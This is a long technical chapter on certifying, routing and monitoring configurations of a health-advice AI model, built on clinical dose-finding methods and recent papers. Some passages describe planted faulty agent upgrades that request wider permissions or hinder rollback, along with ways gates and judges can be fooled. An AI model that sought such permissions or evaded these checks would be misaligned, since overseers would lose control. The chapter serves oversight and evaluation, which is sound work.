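When a team changes two settings at once, it may be able to rank only some of the combinations by harm. Such a ranking is called a partial order. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) deal with this for pairs of drugs in *The Ci3+3 Design for Dual-Agent Combination Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*. They assume that toxicity never falls when the dose of either drug rises, so a high dose of both is at least as toxic as a low dose of both. But nobody can say beforehand whether a medium dose of the first drug with a high dose of the second is more toxic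 than the reverse.

With three doses of each drug, there are nine combinations, and the partial order ranks 27 of the 36 possible pairs. This ranking can still save many tests. The design excludes a combination, and every combination that raises one or both doses further, when at least three patients have tried it and there is more than a 95% probability that it is over the toxicity limit. For example, if the medium dose of both drugs is too toxic, the trial also excludes three other combinations.

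The trial first follows a fixed path, raising the dose of one drug at a time. When it can go no higher, it tests the combinations around that point, including some off the path.

An AI team could use the same design for three reasoning budgets and three levels of web access only if harm never falls as either increases, which may not be true. More reasoning might lead the assistant further into a mistaken idea when it has no web access, but help it notice that a website is unreliable when it does. No single ordering of the reasoning budgets from least to most harmful would then be correct at every level of web access.

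Yuan and colleagues also adjust the final toxicity estimates to fit the assumed order. If a team observed harm rates of 1%, 3%, 1.2% and 1% at four successive levels of one setting, with equal data at each level, the same adjustment would change the last three rates to 1.7%. Level 2 would then appear to meet a 2% limit.

### Choosing an assumption

An assumption is easiest to defend when it follows from how the setting works.

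| Setting | Assumption to consider | Evidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks everything a looser version blocked, and more | Harm from the answers that get through never rises with strictness | A harmful answer that the looser version blocks and the stricter one allows |
| Tool permissions, where each level includes the previous one | Partial order, only for harm that needs a tool | Less harm with more permissions, such as fewer wrong cancellations once the assistant can also read the calendar |
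| Reasoning budget or sampling temperature | Small changes usually have small effects, in either direction | A sharp difference between neighbouring levels |
| Amount of fine-tuning, rewritten prompts, new model versions | None | Not applicable, because the team tests each one |

Making the filter in the first row stricter can still increase harm of omission, so the team needs to measure that harm separately.

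To check the assumption that harm never falls as the setting increases, the team should include at least one level between the lowest and highest, chosen before seeing any results. If that level has a 3% harm rate and a higher one has 1%, a comparison of 1,000 conversations at each has about a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Finding no such reversal supports the assumption only weakly, because untested levels could still violate it.

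The team can still use a plausible order of harm to decide which levels to test first or skip, as long as it tests the exact level that users will get.

The triple budget should therefore go through safety screening as a new candidate. Testing it at a 5% cut-off adds another chance of error, so the probability of certifying at least one unsafe configuration across both rounds could be as high as 10%. To keep that probability at 5%, the team has to reserve part of the 5% for later candidates before the first round begins.

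## Harm that depends on the user and the situation

C3 passed the offline gate with 10 seriously misleading replies in 1,000 test conversations. Suppose 900 of those conversations were with ordinary users and 100 were with users in distress, and each group received 5 of the misleading replies. The harm rate is then about 0.6% for ordinary users and 5% for users in distress. C3 meets the 2% limit overall but appears to exceed it in the group most likely to be hurt by bad advice.

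If C3 served all 20,000 daily conversations, each group would get about 100 seriously misleading conversations a day, so the tenth of users in distress would bear half the harm. The overall rate would stay within 2% until nearly a third of users were in distress. A 2% limit on the average could allow a harm rate of 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic, if nobody else is harmed.

### What 100 conversations can show

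The 95% confidence interval for the harm rate among users in distress is 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 2%, the team would see 5 or more harmful conversations in 100 about 5% of the time. The data suggest, but don't prove, that C3 is over the limit for these users.

The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger. If distress were unrelated to harm, there would be about a 0.15% chance that 5 or more of the 10 misleading replies went to these 100 users. Even if the team had checked 20 groups of this size before noticing the pattern, the chance of finding any group with 5 or more would be at most 3%.

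The number of extra conversations the team needs depends on what it wants to show. If C3's true rate in this group is 5%, about 300 new conversations give nearly a 90% chance of showing that the rate is above 2%. If the true rate is 1%, the team needs about 1,000 for a 79% chance of certifying C3 for the group at a 5% cut-off. The team should sample this group separately, because only a tenth of a random sample would come from it.

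### The same safety instructions in sixteen languages

Language can also change a configuration's risk. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran simulations in which ten AI agents played residents of a facility, and an authority figure put them under growing sexual and social pressure over 15 turns. Some agents had a short passage in their system prompt telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied the share of agents with this passage from none to all, and scored each run with an index:

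index = z(private monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is how many standard deviations that kind of speech was above or below average. A higher index is meant to indicate a less healthy group.

The first experiment used Llama 3.3 70B for 150 runs in English and Japanese. As the share of agents with the safety passage rose from none to all, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. A second experiment covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs. Adding the passage to every agent lowered the index in eight languages, including English, Russian and Spanish, and raised it in the other eight, including Dutch, French and Chinese.

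Over the whole second experiment, the eight languages where the index had risen showed no significant increase as a group. The two sets of languages differed significantly only in private monologue, which the software detected from parentheses and asterisks, and not in sexual content or protective speech. The index can therefore rise without any increase in harmful content, which makes the reversal less alarming.

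Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, didn't reproduce the Japanese reversal. Fukui acknowledges that agents writing in Japanese may have been reacting to the change of language, since the safety passage was in English in every run. No native speakers reviewed the translations. The abstract calls all four studies preregistered, but the methods section describes the first, which found the reversal, as exploratory.

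The study is a good reason to test a safety prompt in every language users write in, but it doesn't justify concluding that safety prompts backfire in Japanese. For the health assistant, C4 is the obvious candidate to check, whose rewritten prompt the team has so far tested only on a mixed sample.

### A separate gate for each group

The simplest response is to apply the 2% limit to each group separately. The correction for multiple testing depends on what a pass allows.

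If a candidate has to pass in every group before anyone gets it, the team can use the largest of its p-values, as it did for several kinds of harm, and correct only for the number of candidates. If a candidate can serve the groups where it passes and not the others, every pairing of a candidate with a group is a separate chance to certify something unsafe. C1, C2 and C3 with two groups make six pairings, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0083. To have the same chance of passing, a candidate needs as many conversations in each group as it previously needed in total.

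The number of conversations needed rises quickly with more groups. Three candidates in 16 languages make 48 pairings, which require 96,000 conversations at 2,000 each. A candidate with a true rate of 1% would pass in any one language about 64% of the time. If the team instead required a pass in all 16, the looser correction would raise the chance of passing in each language to about 92%, but the chance of passing in all of them would be only about 28%.

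Collecting the conversations can take longer than running the tests. Users in distress have about 2,000 conversations a day with the assistant, so the team can gather enough questions from them in a day. Gathering enough from a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic would take 100 days.

The team also has to define the groups before it looks at the results. C3 had 5 harmful conversations in 900 with ordinary users, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003 and would pass easily. But the team separated these users only after seeing where the harm was, so it should confirm the result on new conversations.

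### Borrowing from similar groups

When a group is too small to test alone, a statistical model can borrow strength, which means using results from other groups to improve the estimate. A simple version pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate:

borrowed estimate = (M × overall rate + harmful conversations in the group) / (M + conversations in the group)

M sets how much weight the other groups get, expressed as a number of imaginary conversations at the overall rate. Suppose a small group has 20 conversations, one of them harmful. Its observed rate is 5%, but with M = 100 and an overall rate of 1%, the estimate falls to 1.7%. This is sensible if the groups are alike, because one harmful conversation is weak evidence of a high rate.

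The same formula can hide a group that differs from the rest. These are the estimates for C3 among users in distress:

| M | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no borrowing) | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 1.8% |

With M = 400, C3 appears to meet the limit. A model can estimate M from how much the groups vary, but the estimate is poor with only a few groups. It is safer to borrow data from other groups when deciding what to test next, and to require a group's own data before certifying a configuration for a group the team has reason to think is vulnerable.

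Early drug trials usually have fewer than 100 participants, which gives researchers a strong reason to consider borrowing data across subgroups. In *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) point out that women have a far greater risk of adverse drug effects than men, yet standard dose-finding trials treat all participants as alike. Their procedure, SAFE-T, recommends a dose for each subgroup. It models toxicity and benefit with Gaussian processes, which fit flexible curves and estimate the uncertainty at every dose. It also links the subgroups' curves, so that results from one subgroup inform the estimates for the others.

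SAFE-T gives the first participants the lowest dose, which it presumes to be safe. It then explores, moving each subgroup up by at most one untried dose at a time. In its last stage, it looks for the most beneficial dose. Throughout both of these stages, it allows a dose only if

estimated toxicity + ν × uncertainty ≤ limit

where all three quantities are on a transformed scale. The multiplier ν comes from dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of participants still to be treated. With a 10% chance of error and 100 participants, ν is about 3.1. Suppose the limit is 30% and the central estimate of a dose's toxicity is 10%. If the uncertainty is 0.2 on the transformed scale, the upper estimate is about 25%, and SAFE-T allows the dose. If the uncertainty is 0.3, the upper estimate is 36%, and it doesn't.

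In simulations, SAFE-T generally did better than comparable methods, including when subgroup sizes varied. But its safety guarantee depends on the model, and Chien and colleagues warn that such guarantees may rest on untestable assumptions. If the model links two subgroups too closely, good results in one can make a dose look safe in the other.

In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) address this risk in a system that chooses a system prompt for each question. They observe that similarly worded questions can differ greatly in risk, such as how to make a cake and how to make a bomb. Their algorithm sorts questions into types and links the types in two networks, one for usefulness and one for safety. It removes a link when the estimates for two types differ by more than their combined uncertainty. Two types can share data directly only if they are still linked in both networks.

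This rule is sensible, but it can still pool data from types that differ. Every type starts out linked to every other, so the algorithm pools all the data until it has evidence of a difference, and that evidence takes longest to gather for a rare, dangerous type of question. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the algorithm also pools all three, even after it has found that A and C differ.

### Routing

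With routing, a team uses a candidate configuration only where it has certified that candidate, and the incumbent serves everyone else. For example, C3 could answer ordinary users while C0 continues to answer users in distress. If C3 resolves 69% of questions and C0 resolves 55%, the routed system resolves 67.6%. C1, which might be safe enough for everyone, resolves only 60%. At 20,000 conversations a day, routing would resolve about 1,500 more questions daily than using C1 for everyone.

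The team has to check that C0, the incumbent, is safe for any group of users it routes there. C0's harm rate among users in distress, for example, may never have been measured. If that rate is 4%, routing them to C0 protects them only a little, and the team needs a better fallback, perhaps a human adviser.

The router also makes mistakes. Suppose C0's harm rate among users in distress is 1.5%, C3's is 5%, and a classifier recognises 80% of these users. Their harm rate is then

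0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.2%

which is over the limit, even though the team never meant to give them C3. The classifier would have to recognise at least 86% of them. Even that may not be enough, because the people it misses could be at higher risk than those it recognises. Someone who writes calmly about a planned overdose is harder to spot than someone who writes in panic.

The best remedy is to test the classifier, C3 and C0 together as one configuration, on users whom people have independently identified as distressed. If the team tests C3 only on conversations that the classifier labels as ordinary, it will learn the average harm rate for those conversations, but not the rate for the distressed users the classifier missed.

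### Choosing a configuration for each request

A contextual bandit extends routing to contexts described by many features. It sees the context of a request, chooses a configuration and records the result. A model then predicts usefulness and harm for each combination of context and configuration. To add a safety constraint, the team treats the two predictions differently:

1. Exclude every configuration whose estimated harm in this context, plus a margin for uncertainty, is above the limit.
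2. From the rest, choose the one with the highest estimated usefulness, plus a margin for uncertainty.

The algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of harm, so a configuration has to be shown safe before users get it. Its estimate of usefulness is optimistic, so it tries configurations that might be good. If one is less useful than estimated, the algorithm lowers the estimate and tries others.

Here are some invented estimates for a user in distress who asks about a sleeping pill:

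| Configuration | Estimated harm | Pessimistic harm | Estimated resolved | Optimistic resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 55% | 56% |
| C1 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58% | 63% |
| C2 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 64% | 70% |
| C3 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 69% | 75% |

The algorithm chooses C1 because C2's harm rate is too uncertain, even though C2 is probably safe too, and more useful. C2 may then stay excluded, because while it is excluded it gets no live data in this context to reduce that uncertainty. The team can test C2 offline, or the model can use data from other contexts, with the risks already described.

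The margins also depend on the model being correct. Linear models, a common choice, add up a separate contribution from each feature. If distress adds one point to the harm rate and a question about sleeping pills adds another, a linear model predicts an increase of two points when both are present. The real increase could be ten points, which a model with no term for the combination would not capture.

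### Trading safety against benefit

Some designs consider both outcomes for each person without setting a limit on harm. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* describes one that runs two Thompson samplers, one for efficacy and one for safety. For each participant, it combines the two samplers' draws for every dose:

score = w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety

Each dose gets a probability equal to its chance of having the highest score.

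The paper reports 1,000 simulated trials, each with 200 participants, a placebo and three doses. The highest dose was the most effective on average, but it was much less safe for participants who were far from average on one characteristic. With efficacy and safety weighted equally, the simulation's formulas make the highest dose better than the middle one for only about half the participants. A sampler based on efficacy alone gave the highest dose too often and lost even more safety than random assignment. The two-sampler design lost the least safety but also lost some efficacy.

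As with the utility table, benefit can offset harm, so the weight w can't guarantee a limit on harm. The design also gives every dose a minimum probability so that the trial can estimate the effects of all of them. The paper recommends 10%, so a participant for whom the highest dose is clearly dangerous would still have at least a 10% chance of getting it. An operator who wants a minimum share for every configuration should apply it only among those that are safe for the current user.

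Zhang and colleagues' prompt router has similar weaknesses. It maximises a weighted sum of usefulness and safety, and its estimates of both are optimistic, so uncertainty about a prompt's safety makes the router more likely to try that prompt. It also begins by choosing prompts at random, although Zhang and colleagues call random exploration unacceptable where the stakes are high. Data collected offline could shorten this random phase.

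The experiments used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 90 system prompts and 6,000 questions, and other models scored the answers. The router's total reward was about 5% higher than the strongest alternative's. The 10.98% gain given in the abstract is over a weaker alternative. The results suggest that choosing prompts by context can help, but not that the router would keep harm below a limit.

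### Average limits and limits at each decision

"At most 2% harm" can mean several things, and they protect different people.

| Where the limit applies | What has to be within it | What it can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | Average harm over all requests | A high rate in a small group, or early harm offset by later safety |
| Each listed group | Average harm in the group | A high rate in part of a group |
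| Each request | Expected harm, given the known context | Bad luck, and risks the context doesn't reveal |
| Each outcome | The harm that actually occurs, with high probability | A few outcomes of any severity |

C3 meets the first limit and probably fails the second. A limit on each request is stricter than a limit on each group, because if the expected harm of every request is within 2%, so is the average for any group the team can define from the context. But two conversations are rarely the same, so the team can't measure the rate for each context directly and has to estimate it with a model. Even a limit on each request applies to an average over anything the context doesn't reveal. If 10% of the users who seem calm are in distress, the expected harm for a user who seems calm is an average over those in distress and those who aren't.

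Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue that limiting expected harm isn't enough when a stronger action also makes the outcome less predictable. In their model, an action such as a drug dose has a strength between 0 and 1, and a known response curve converts this into an effect. The cost is

cost = effect × (average cost for this context + random variation)

A larger effect therefore increases both the average cost and its spread. To keep the actual cost within the limit with probability 1 − δ, their algorithm requires

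effect × (average cost + κ × √(2 × ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit

where κ describes the size of the random variation. Suppose the average cost at full strength is 1, the limit is 1, and κ is 0.5. A rule about expected cost allows full strength, and if the variation is symmetric, the actual cost will exceed the limit about half the time. With δ = 1%, the stricter rule allows only about 40% of the full effect.

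The average harm is not known beforehand, so the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of it and an optimistic estimate of the benefit. Its total loss of benefit, compared with an ideal policy that uses the true values of both and meets the same limit, grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions therefore roughly double the total loss and halve the average loss per decision.

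In a comparison at ten limits, the actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of decisions with this algorithm and in 13% to 24% with a method that limits expected cost. A large gap is unsurprising because the other method wasn't designed to control actual costs, and Dragazis and Pacchiano say that comparing the two directly isn't entirely appropriate. Their test on real data used battery measurements, and they leave a thorough clinical test to future work.

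This stricter limit changes nothing for harm that either happens or doesn't, because requiring no harm with 98% probability in a given context is the same as requiring a harm rate of at most 2% in that context. It matters for severity scores, where it becomes the tail limit from the section on defining harm, applied to each request. An AI team would also have trouble meeting the model's assumptions. The algorithm always has a safe option because an action of strength 0 does no harm, but an assistant that refuses to answer can cause serious harm by omission. Changes to prompts or tool permissions also lack a strength that scales benefit and harm together.

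### Misread and misreported context

If harm limits depend on who the user is, the team has to identify users correctly. Suppose the team certifies C4, which has a blunter prompt, for clinicians only. C4 misleads clinicians in 0.5% of conversations and other people in 6%. If a fifth of the people who claim to be clinicians aren't, the overall harm rate for this group is 1.6%. The clinician service would appear to meet its 2% limit, while the non-clinicians using it faced three times that risk.

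The share of false claims is also likely to grow once people learn what a claim gets them. Before the team introduces the clinician service, people have no reason to lie about their jobs, so false claims will look rare in old conversations. Users in distress may learn to hide it if mentioning it makes the assistant more cautious. If this lowered the classifier's success rate in the routing example from 90% to 70%, the harm rate among users in distress would rise from 1.85% to 2.55%.

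Developers of general-purpose models also set limits by user. In 2026, Anthropic offered one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, and OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions to selected users. Restricting access can make sense when the same ability helps a professional protect a computer network and an attacker break into it. How well this protects the public depends on how well the developer checks who gets access and what they do with it.

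An operator can check users' professional registration instead of accepting their claims, and can limit what unverified accounts can do. Checks exclude some honest users, such as a nurse whose country has no online register. The operator can also measure harm among users of the less restricted configuration once it is released, starting with a canary release, so that the data reflect how people behave under the new rules. A sudden increase in the share of users who claim to be clinicians would be an early warning. For grave harm, the operator should also assume that some people will get past these safeguards, and require that the risk be tolerable even for them.

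### Groups nobody listed

The team can test only the groups it thinks of. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation, because considering more attributes creates more subgroups with fewer people in each. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a user is pregnant or over 70, make 1,024 combinations. A day of the assistant's traffic would provide about 20 conversations per combination on average, and many combinations would have none.

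A small unlisted group can suffer badly without raising the overall harm rate much. If a group makes up 2% of users and half of its conversations are harmful, it adds only one percentage point.

The team can read the harmful conversations it finds and look for common features, then test any suspected group on new data. It can also search for weak spots with the adaptive audits from the section on screening, and send C0 any requests that look unlike the test data. This last measure limits the damage from a new configuration, but it doesn't help a group that C0 already serves badly.

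### Justifying unequal treatment

Routing gives some people a less useful assistant. In the example, users in distress keep C0, which resolves 55% of their questions, while everyone else gets C3, which resolves 69% of theirs. The reason is that C3 appears to mislead users in distress far more often. Giving everyone C3 would treat people identically but leave users in distress with about nine times the risk of being misled that other users face.

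The justification is weaker when the only difference is how much the team has tested. Suppose C3 has passed in English, but the team has only 50 test conversations in Turkish. Keeping Turkish speakers on C0 is reasonable for a few weeks. If it lasts a year, they get worse service because the operator chose not to pay for the test. Chien and colleagues make a similar point about drug trials, which can lead to dose recommendations that don't suit under-represented groups.

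An operator can record whether each restriction is based on evidence of harm or on a lack of evidence, and set a deadline for testing those that lack evidence. The operator should also compare usefulness between groups, because a fallback that is safe but rarely helps can leave people worse off. If a configuration such as C1 is safe for everyone and nearly as useful as the routed system, giving it to all users avoids the problem. In this example, doing so would resolve about 1,500 fewer questions a day, so the operator would have to decide whether equal treatment is worth that loss.

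## Keeping the choice valid after release

Suppose the team chose C2, the configuration with the quadrupled reasoning budget. C2 now serves every user, and C0 stays ready as the fallback. C2 passed the gate on the questions people were asking during the test, but both C2 and the questions can change.

### Why a certificate expires

A change in what users ask can make the choice invalid, even if the configuration stays the same. In the screening example, C2 did much worse on questions about combining medicines, and it exceeds the 2% limit once these make up more than about 36% of conversations.

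The configuration can also change without the team's knowledge. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's new model version or an updated document library can alter an assistant's behaviour without a visible change in the surrounding code. C5, which searches the web, would be the hardest to keep fixed, because the team can freeze the search tool but not the pages it finds.

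Model updates can affect performance more than the team's own changes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven versions of a tool that turns recordings of medical visits into chart entries. The first four versions differed mainly in prompts and data structure, and their median scores were all between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer models, and its median was about 95%. A provider's update could also make a particular product worse.

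Finally, people edit the winner, and even one line added to C2's prompt to fix a complaint makes it a new candidate.

### Which changes go back to the gate

A change should go back to the full gate if it could affect replies on any topic, or if it lets the assistant do something new. A smaller test is enough if the change can affect only a small, identifiable share of conversations, or shouldn't affect replies at all.

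| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a minor one from the provider | Full gate |
| Any rewording of the system prompt | Full gate |
| New tool permission or looser filter | Full gate |
| Corrected leaflet for one drug in the assistant's library | Regression suite, plus questions about that drug |
| New page layout or faster server | Regression suite |
| Return to an earlier configuration whose certificate is still valid | None before the switch |

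Zhou calls a frozen set of important cases and past failures the regression suite. The team reruns it after each change and looks for broken requirements, such as a missing warning, without requiring identical text. The suite can catch a failure that has come back, but the team can't use it to certify a harm rate because its cases aren't a random sample of conversations.

The leaflet needs less testing because it affects few conversations. If 1% of conversations concern that drug and C2's true harm rate is 0.8%, the rate can't exceed 1.8% even if every one of those conversations causes harm. A second change affecting another 1% would raise the worst case to 2.8%, so the team has to add up the shares of conversations its small changes affect. This argument doesn't work for grave harm, because 1% of conversations is well above the 0.05% limit.

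*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a change of wording as an example of a low-impact change. That seems too lenient for a system prompt, since one line capping reply length lowered the score of Anthropic's coding tool by 3% on an evaluation.

Full retesting may also cost less than expected. Shah and colleagues spent about $3,600 on computing for each new version, after clinicians had spent 919 hours writing the scoring criteria. However, all seven versions were tested on the same 823 cases, so the developers could have tuned later versions to those cases. To prevent this, a gate needs new conversations for each test.

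### Four states for an update

Lonkar's paper is about agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows, but the procedure would work equally well for changes that people propose. Each update moves through four states:

1. **Candidate.** The team freezes the proposed update.
2. **Audit-passed.** The update has passed statistical tests on fresh data, along with fixed checks such as which tools it may use.
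3. **Canary.** The update runs with limited traffic, permissions or workload.
4. **Committed.** The update has met canary criteria that the team wrote down beforehand, and it becomes the lasting configuration.

An update that fails the audit never reaches users. If it fails the canary, the incumbent returns.

To pass the audit, an update must beat the incumbent by a meaningful margin on at least one main objective. It must also not be much worse than a fixed reference version on any protected measure, which for the health assistant would include harm. The reference stays the same when the incumbent changes, so small declines over successive updates can't add up to a large one, as they could if each update were compared only with the incumbent.

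To change the reference, the team has to compare the new one with the old one in a separate "bridge" test. Suppose an update may be at most 0.3 percentage points more harmful than the reference, and the team has replaced the reference twice, with a tolerance of 0.2 points each time. If none of the tests was wrong, the current configuration is at most 0.7 points more harmful than the original reference.

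The audit also corrects for an automatic judge that favours new versions. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each, with a judge that overrated the harmful ones enough to make them look beneficial. A rule that used the judge's ratings uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while a second rule that corrected for the judge's bias, measured on a separate sample, accepted none. But when that sample understated the bias, the second rule accepted harmful updates in every campaign. Lonkar hasn't tested the procedure on a real agent.

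The update must stay frozen during the canary, or the team will no longer be monitoring what it tested. If a provider changes the underlying model after five days of a seven-day canary and the harm rate rises from 0.8% to 4%, the average for the week is still only 1.7%. That is below the permitted 2%, so the team would commit a configuration with twice the permitted harm rate. A team that rents its model should ask the provider for a fixed version. If the provider won't offer one, the team can rerun the same set of questions every day, which can at least reveal large changes.

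The record should let someone else reconstruct the decision. For the audit, Lonkar would log which test cases the team used, the versions of the judge and its scoring rules, and whether anyone developing the update saw the results. If they did, those cases are no longer fresh for the next version. The canary log holds hashes of the candidate and the incumbent. A hash is a short code computed from a system's files that changes if any file changes. The log also holds the start and end times, the amount of traffic, the measurements, any alarms, and the reason for any rollback.

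It should also distinguish an update that proved harmful from one that lacked enough evidence to pass. C0 or C2 keeps running in both cases, but an update that lacked evidence may deserve a larger test.

### Spending an error allowance over ten updates

Every update, like the triple reasoning budget in the earlier example, is another chance for an unsafe configuration to pass the safety screen. If ten updates are all just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

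Suppose the team allows itself a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe update to C2, on top of the 5% it spent on the original six candidates. Lonkar's schedule gives each update a smaller share than the one before:

share for update j = (6 / π²) × 5% / j²

These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates there are. Lonkar divides each share among several measures and reserves part of it for errors in evaluating the judge. Here the team has one measure and human labels, so the whole share goes to one test. The table assumes 1,000 new conversations per update and a 2% limit.

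| Update | Share of the allowance | Harmful conversations permitted | Chance that an update with a 1% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 11 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 9 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 8 | 33% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.19% to 0.08% | 7 | 22% |
| 7 to 10 | 0.06% to 0.03% | 6 | 13% |

The ten updates use 4.7% and leave 0.3% for all later ones. The team can make up for the stricter cut-offs by collecting more data. For a 90% chance of passing, an update with a 1% harm rate needs about 1,400 conversations if it comes first and about 3,200 if it comes tenth.

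If the team knows it will make no more than ten updates, it can give each one 0.5%. Every update then passes if it has at most 9 harmful conversations in 1,000. I would choose this for the health assistant, because the declining schedule sets the strictest limits for later updates, which may be just as important as the first.

A rejected update also uses up its share of the error allowance, and Lonkar doesn't allow the count to restart after a rejection or a rollback. A team that renews its allowance every January can still honestly claim a 5% chance of error, but only per year.

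### A simulation of governed upgrades

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar staged procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each skill, they prepared 14 upgrades, 6 good and 8 with planted faults. The faults included requests for wider permissions and changes that made it harder to restore the old version.

In a screening test repeated with 5 random seeds, the checks before activation caught 6 of the 8 faulty upgrades for each skill and accepted all the good ones. The two they missed changed the robot's behaviour too little to cross the thresholds, but Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught them.

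A separate experiment, with 15 seeds and six rounds of upgrades, compared three policies. These are the results in the final round:

| Policy | Task success | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Staged checks | 67.4% | 0% |

The staged checks reduced unsafe activations by 60 percentage points (p = 0.003). Task success was 5.5 points lower than with immediate upgrades. Qin and colleagues treat this difference as probably real, though it could be due to chance (p = 0.094). Staged checks raised success by only 1.9 points over never upgrading, about a quarter of the 7.4 points that immediate upgrades gained. This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues' claim that staged checks preserve most of the benefit of upgrading.

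Qin and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so they could count how many faulty upgrades the checks missed, which isn't possible in a real deployment. But they acknowledge that they designed both the checks and the faults around the same four kinds of incompatibility. The simulation therefore can't show how often real upgrades are faulty, or how well the checks would find a kind of fault the researchers hadn't anticipated. Recovery is also easier in the simulation than it would be on a physical robot, yet rollback succeeded in only about 80% of attempts.

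An operator can run the same kind of test on its own gate. The health-assistant team could write eight deliberately bad versions of C2, such as one that never mentions emergency care, and slip them in among the real candidates. If the gate caught all eight, the team could be 95% confident that it catches at least 69% of faults like these.

### Drift in the questions and drift in the harm

After release, the team has to watch for changes in both the inputs and the system's performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for treating these as separate hypothesis tests. One checks whether the inputs still come from the same population as before, and the other checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount or below a fixed standard. Their paper covers models that predict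 outcomes such as diagnoses and leaves out language models, but the distinction applies to both.

For the input test, the team compares this week's questions with those from the original test by topic, language or length, which requires no harm labels. With 20,000 conversations a day, the test would clearly detect a rise in questions about combining medicines from 10% to 12% within a day, but that rise would increase C2's harm rate only from 0.8% to about 0.9%. An input alarm therefore justifies a closer look but not withdrawing C2.

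The input test can also miss a serious problem. If a regulator withdraws a sleeping pill, people may keep asking the same questions about it, but last month's correct answer is now dangerous. Only the harm test can detect this, and it needs recent labelled conversations. The harm test should therefore run all the time, not only after the input test raises an alarm.

Wald's test, as used in the canary, would be slow to detect a new problem after release. Its running score falls with each harmless conversation, so after months of good results it would take a long time to rise again. CUSUM solves this by resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero. With the same alarm threshold of 2.94, a rise to a 4% harm rate sets off the alarm after roughly 300 labelled conversations. If C2's rate stays at 0.8%, false alarms occur less than once per 100,000 labelled conversations.

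The fewer conversations the team labels, the more people C2 misleads before the team finds out. At a 4% harm rate, C2 would mislead 800 people a day. If the team labels 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, it detects the problem after about a day and a half, when C2 has misled about 1,200 people. If it labels 20 a day, detection takes 15 days, and C2 misleads 12,000 people in that time.

An automatic judge can supply more labels, but its accuracy may drift. After the regulator's decision, a judge that still treats the sleeping pill as safe will mark C2's wrong answers as correct, so some labels must come from people who know the current advice.

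Neither test shows whether the assistant still benefits people. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring performance, tracking whether the clinical benefit lasts, and running trials that can establish cause. It proposes a protocol for deciding which warning signs should trigger a formal study.

### Practice and rules in medical AI

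Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some makers may have plans they didn't publish, and the share may have changed since.

US rules let medical device makers agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. It describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Akin Gump, *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). The maker can then release the covered changes without a new application for each, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations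 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance isn't legally enforceable.

If the health assistant counted as a medical device, its plan might allow any reasoning budget up to C2's, as long as each new budget passed the 2% gate on fresh conversations. Unannounced updates by a model provider would be much harder to plan for.

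Most makers of AI-enabled devices haven't used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study of plans between 2023 and 2025 that called the low use a "missed opportunity". The guidance was still a draft for much of that time, so low use in the early years isn't surprising.

The rules for medical devices that use generative AI remain unsettled. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on these devices sets no requirements, but it raises the possibility that makers would have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October. The next day, Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*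 (2026) still described the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that British regulators are working on their own framework.

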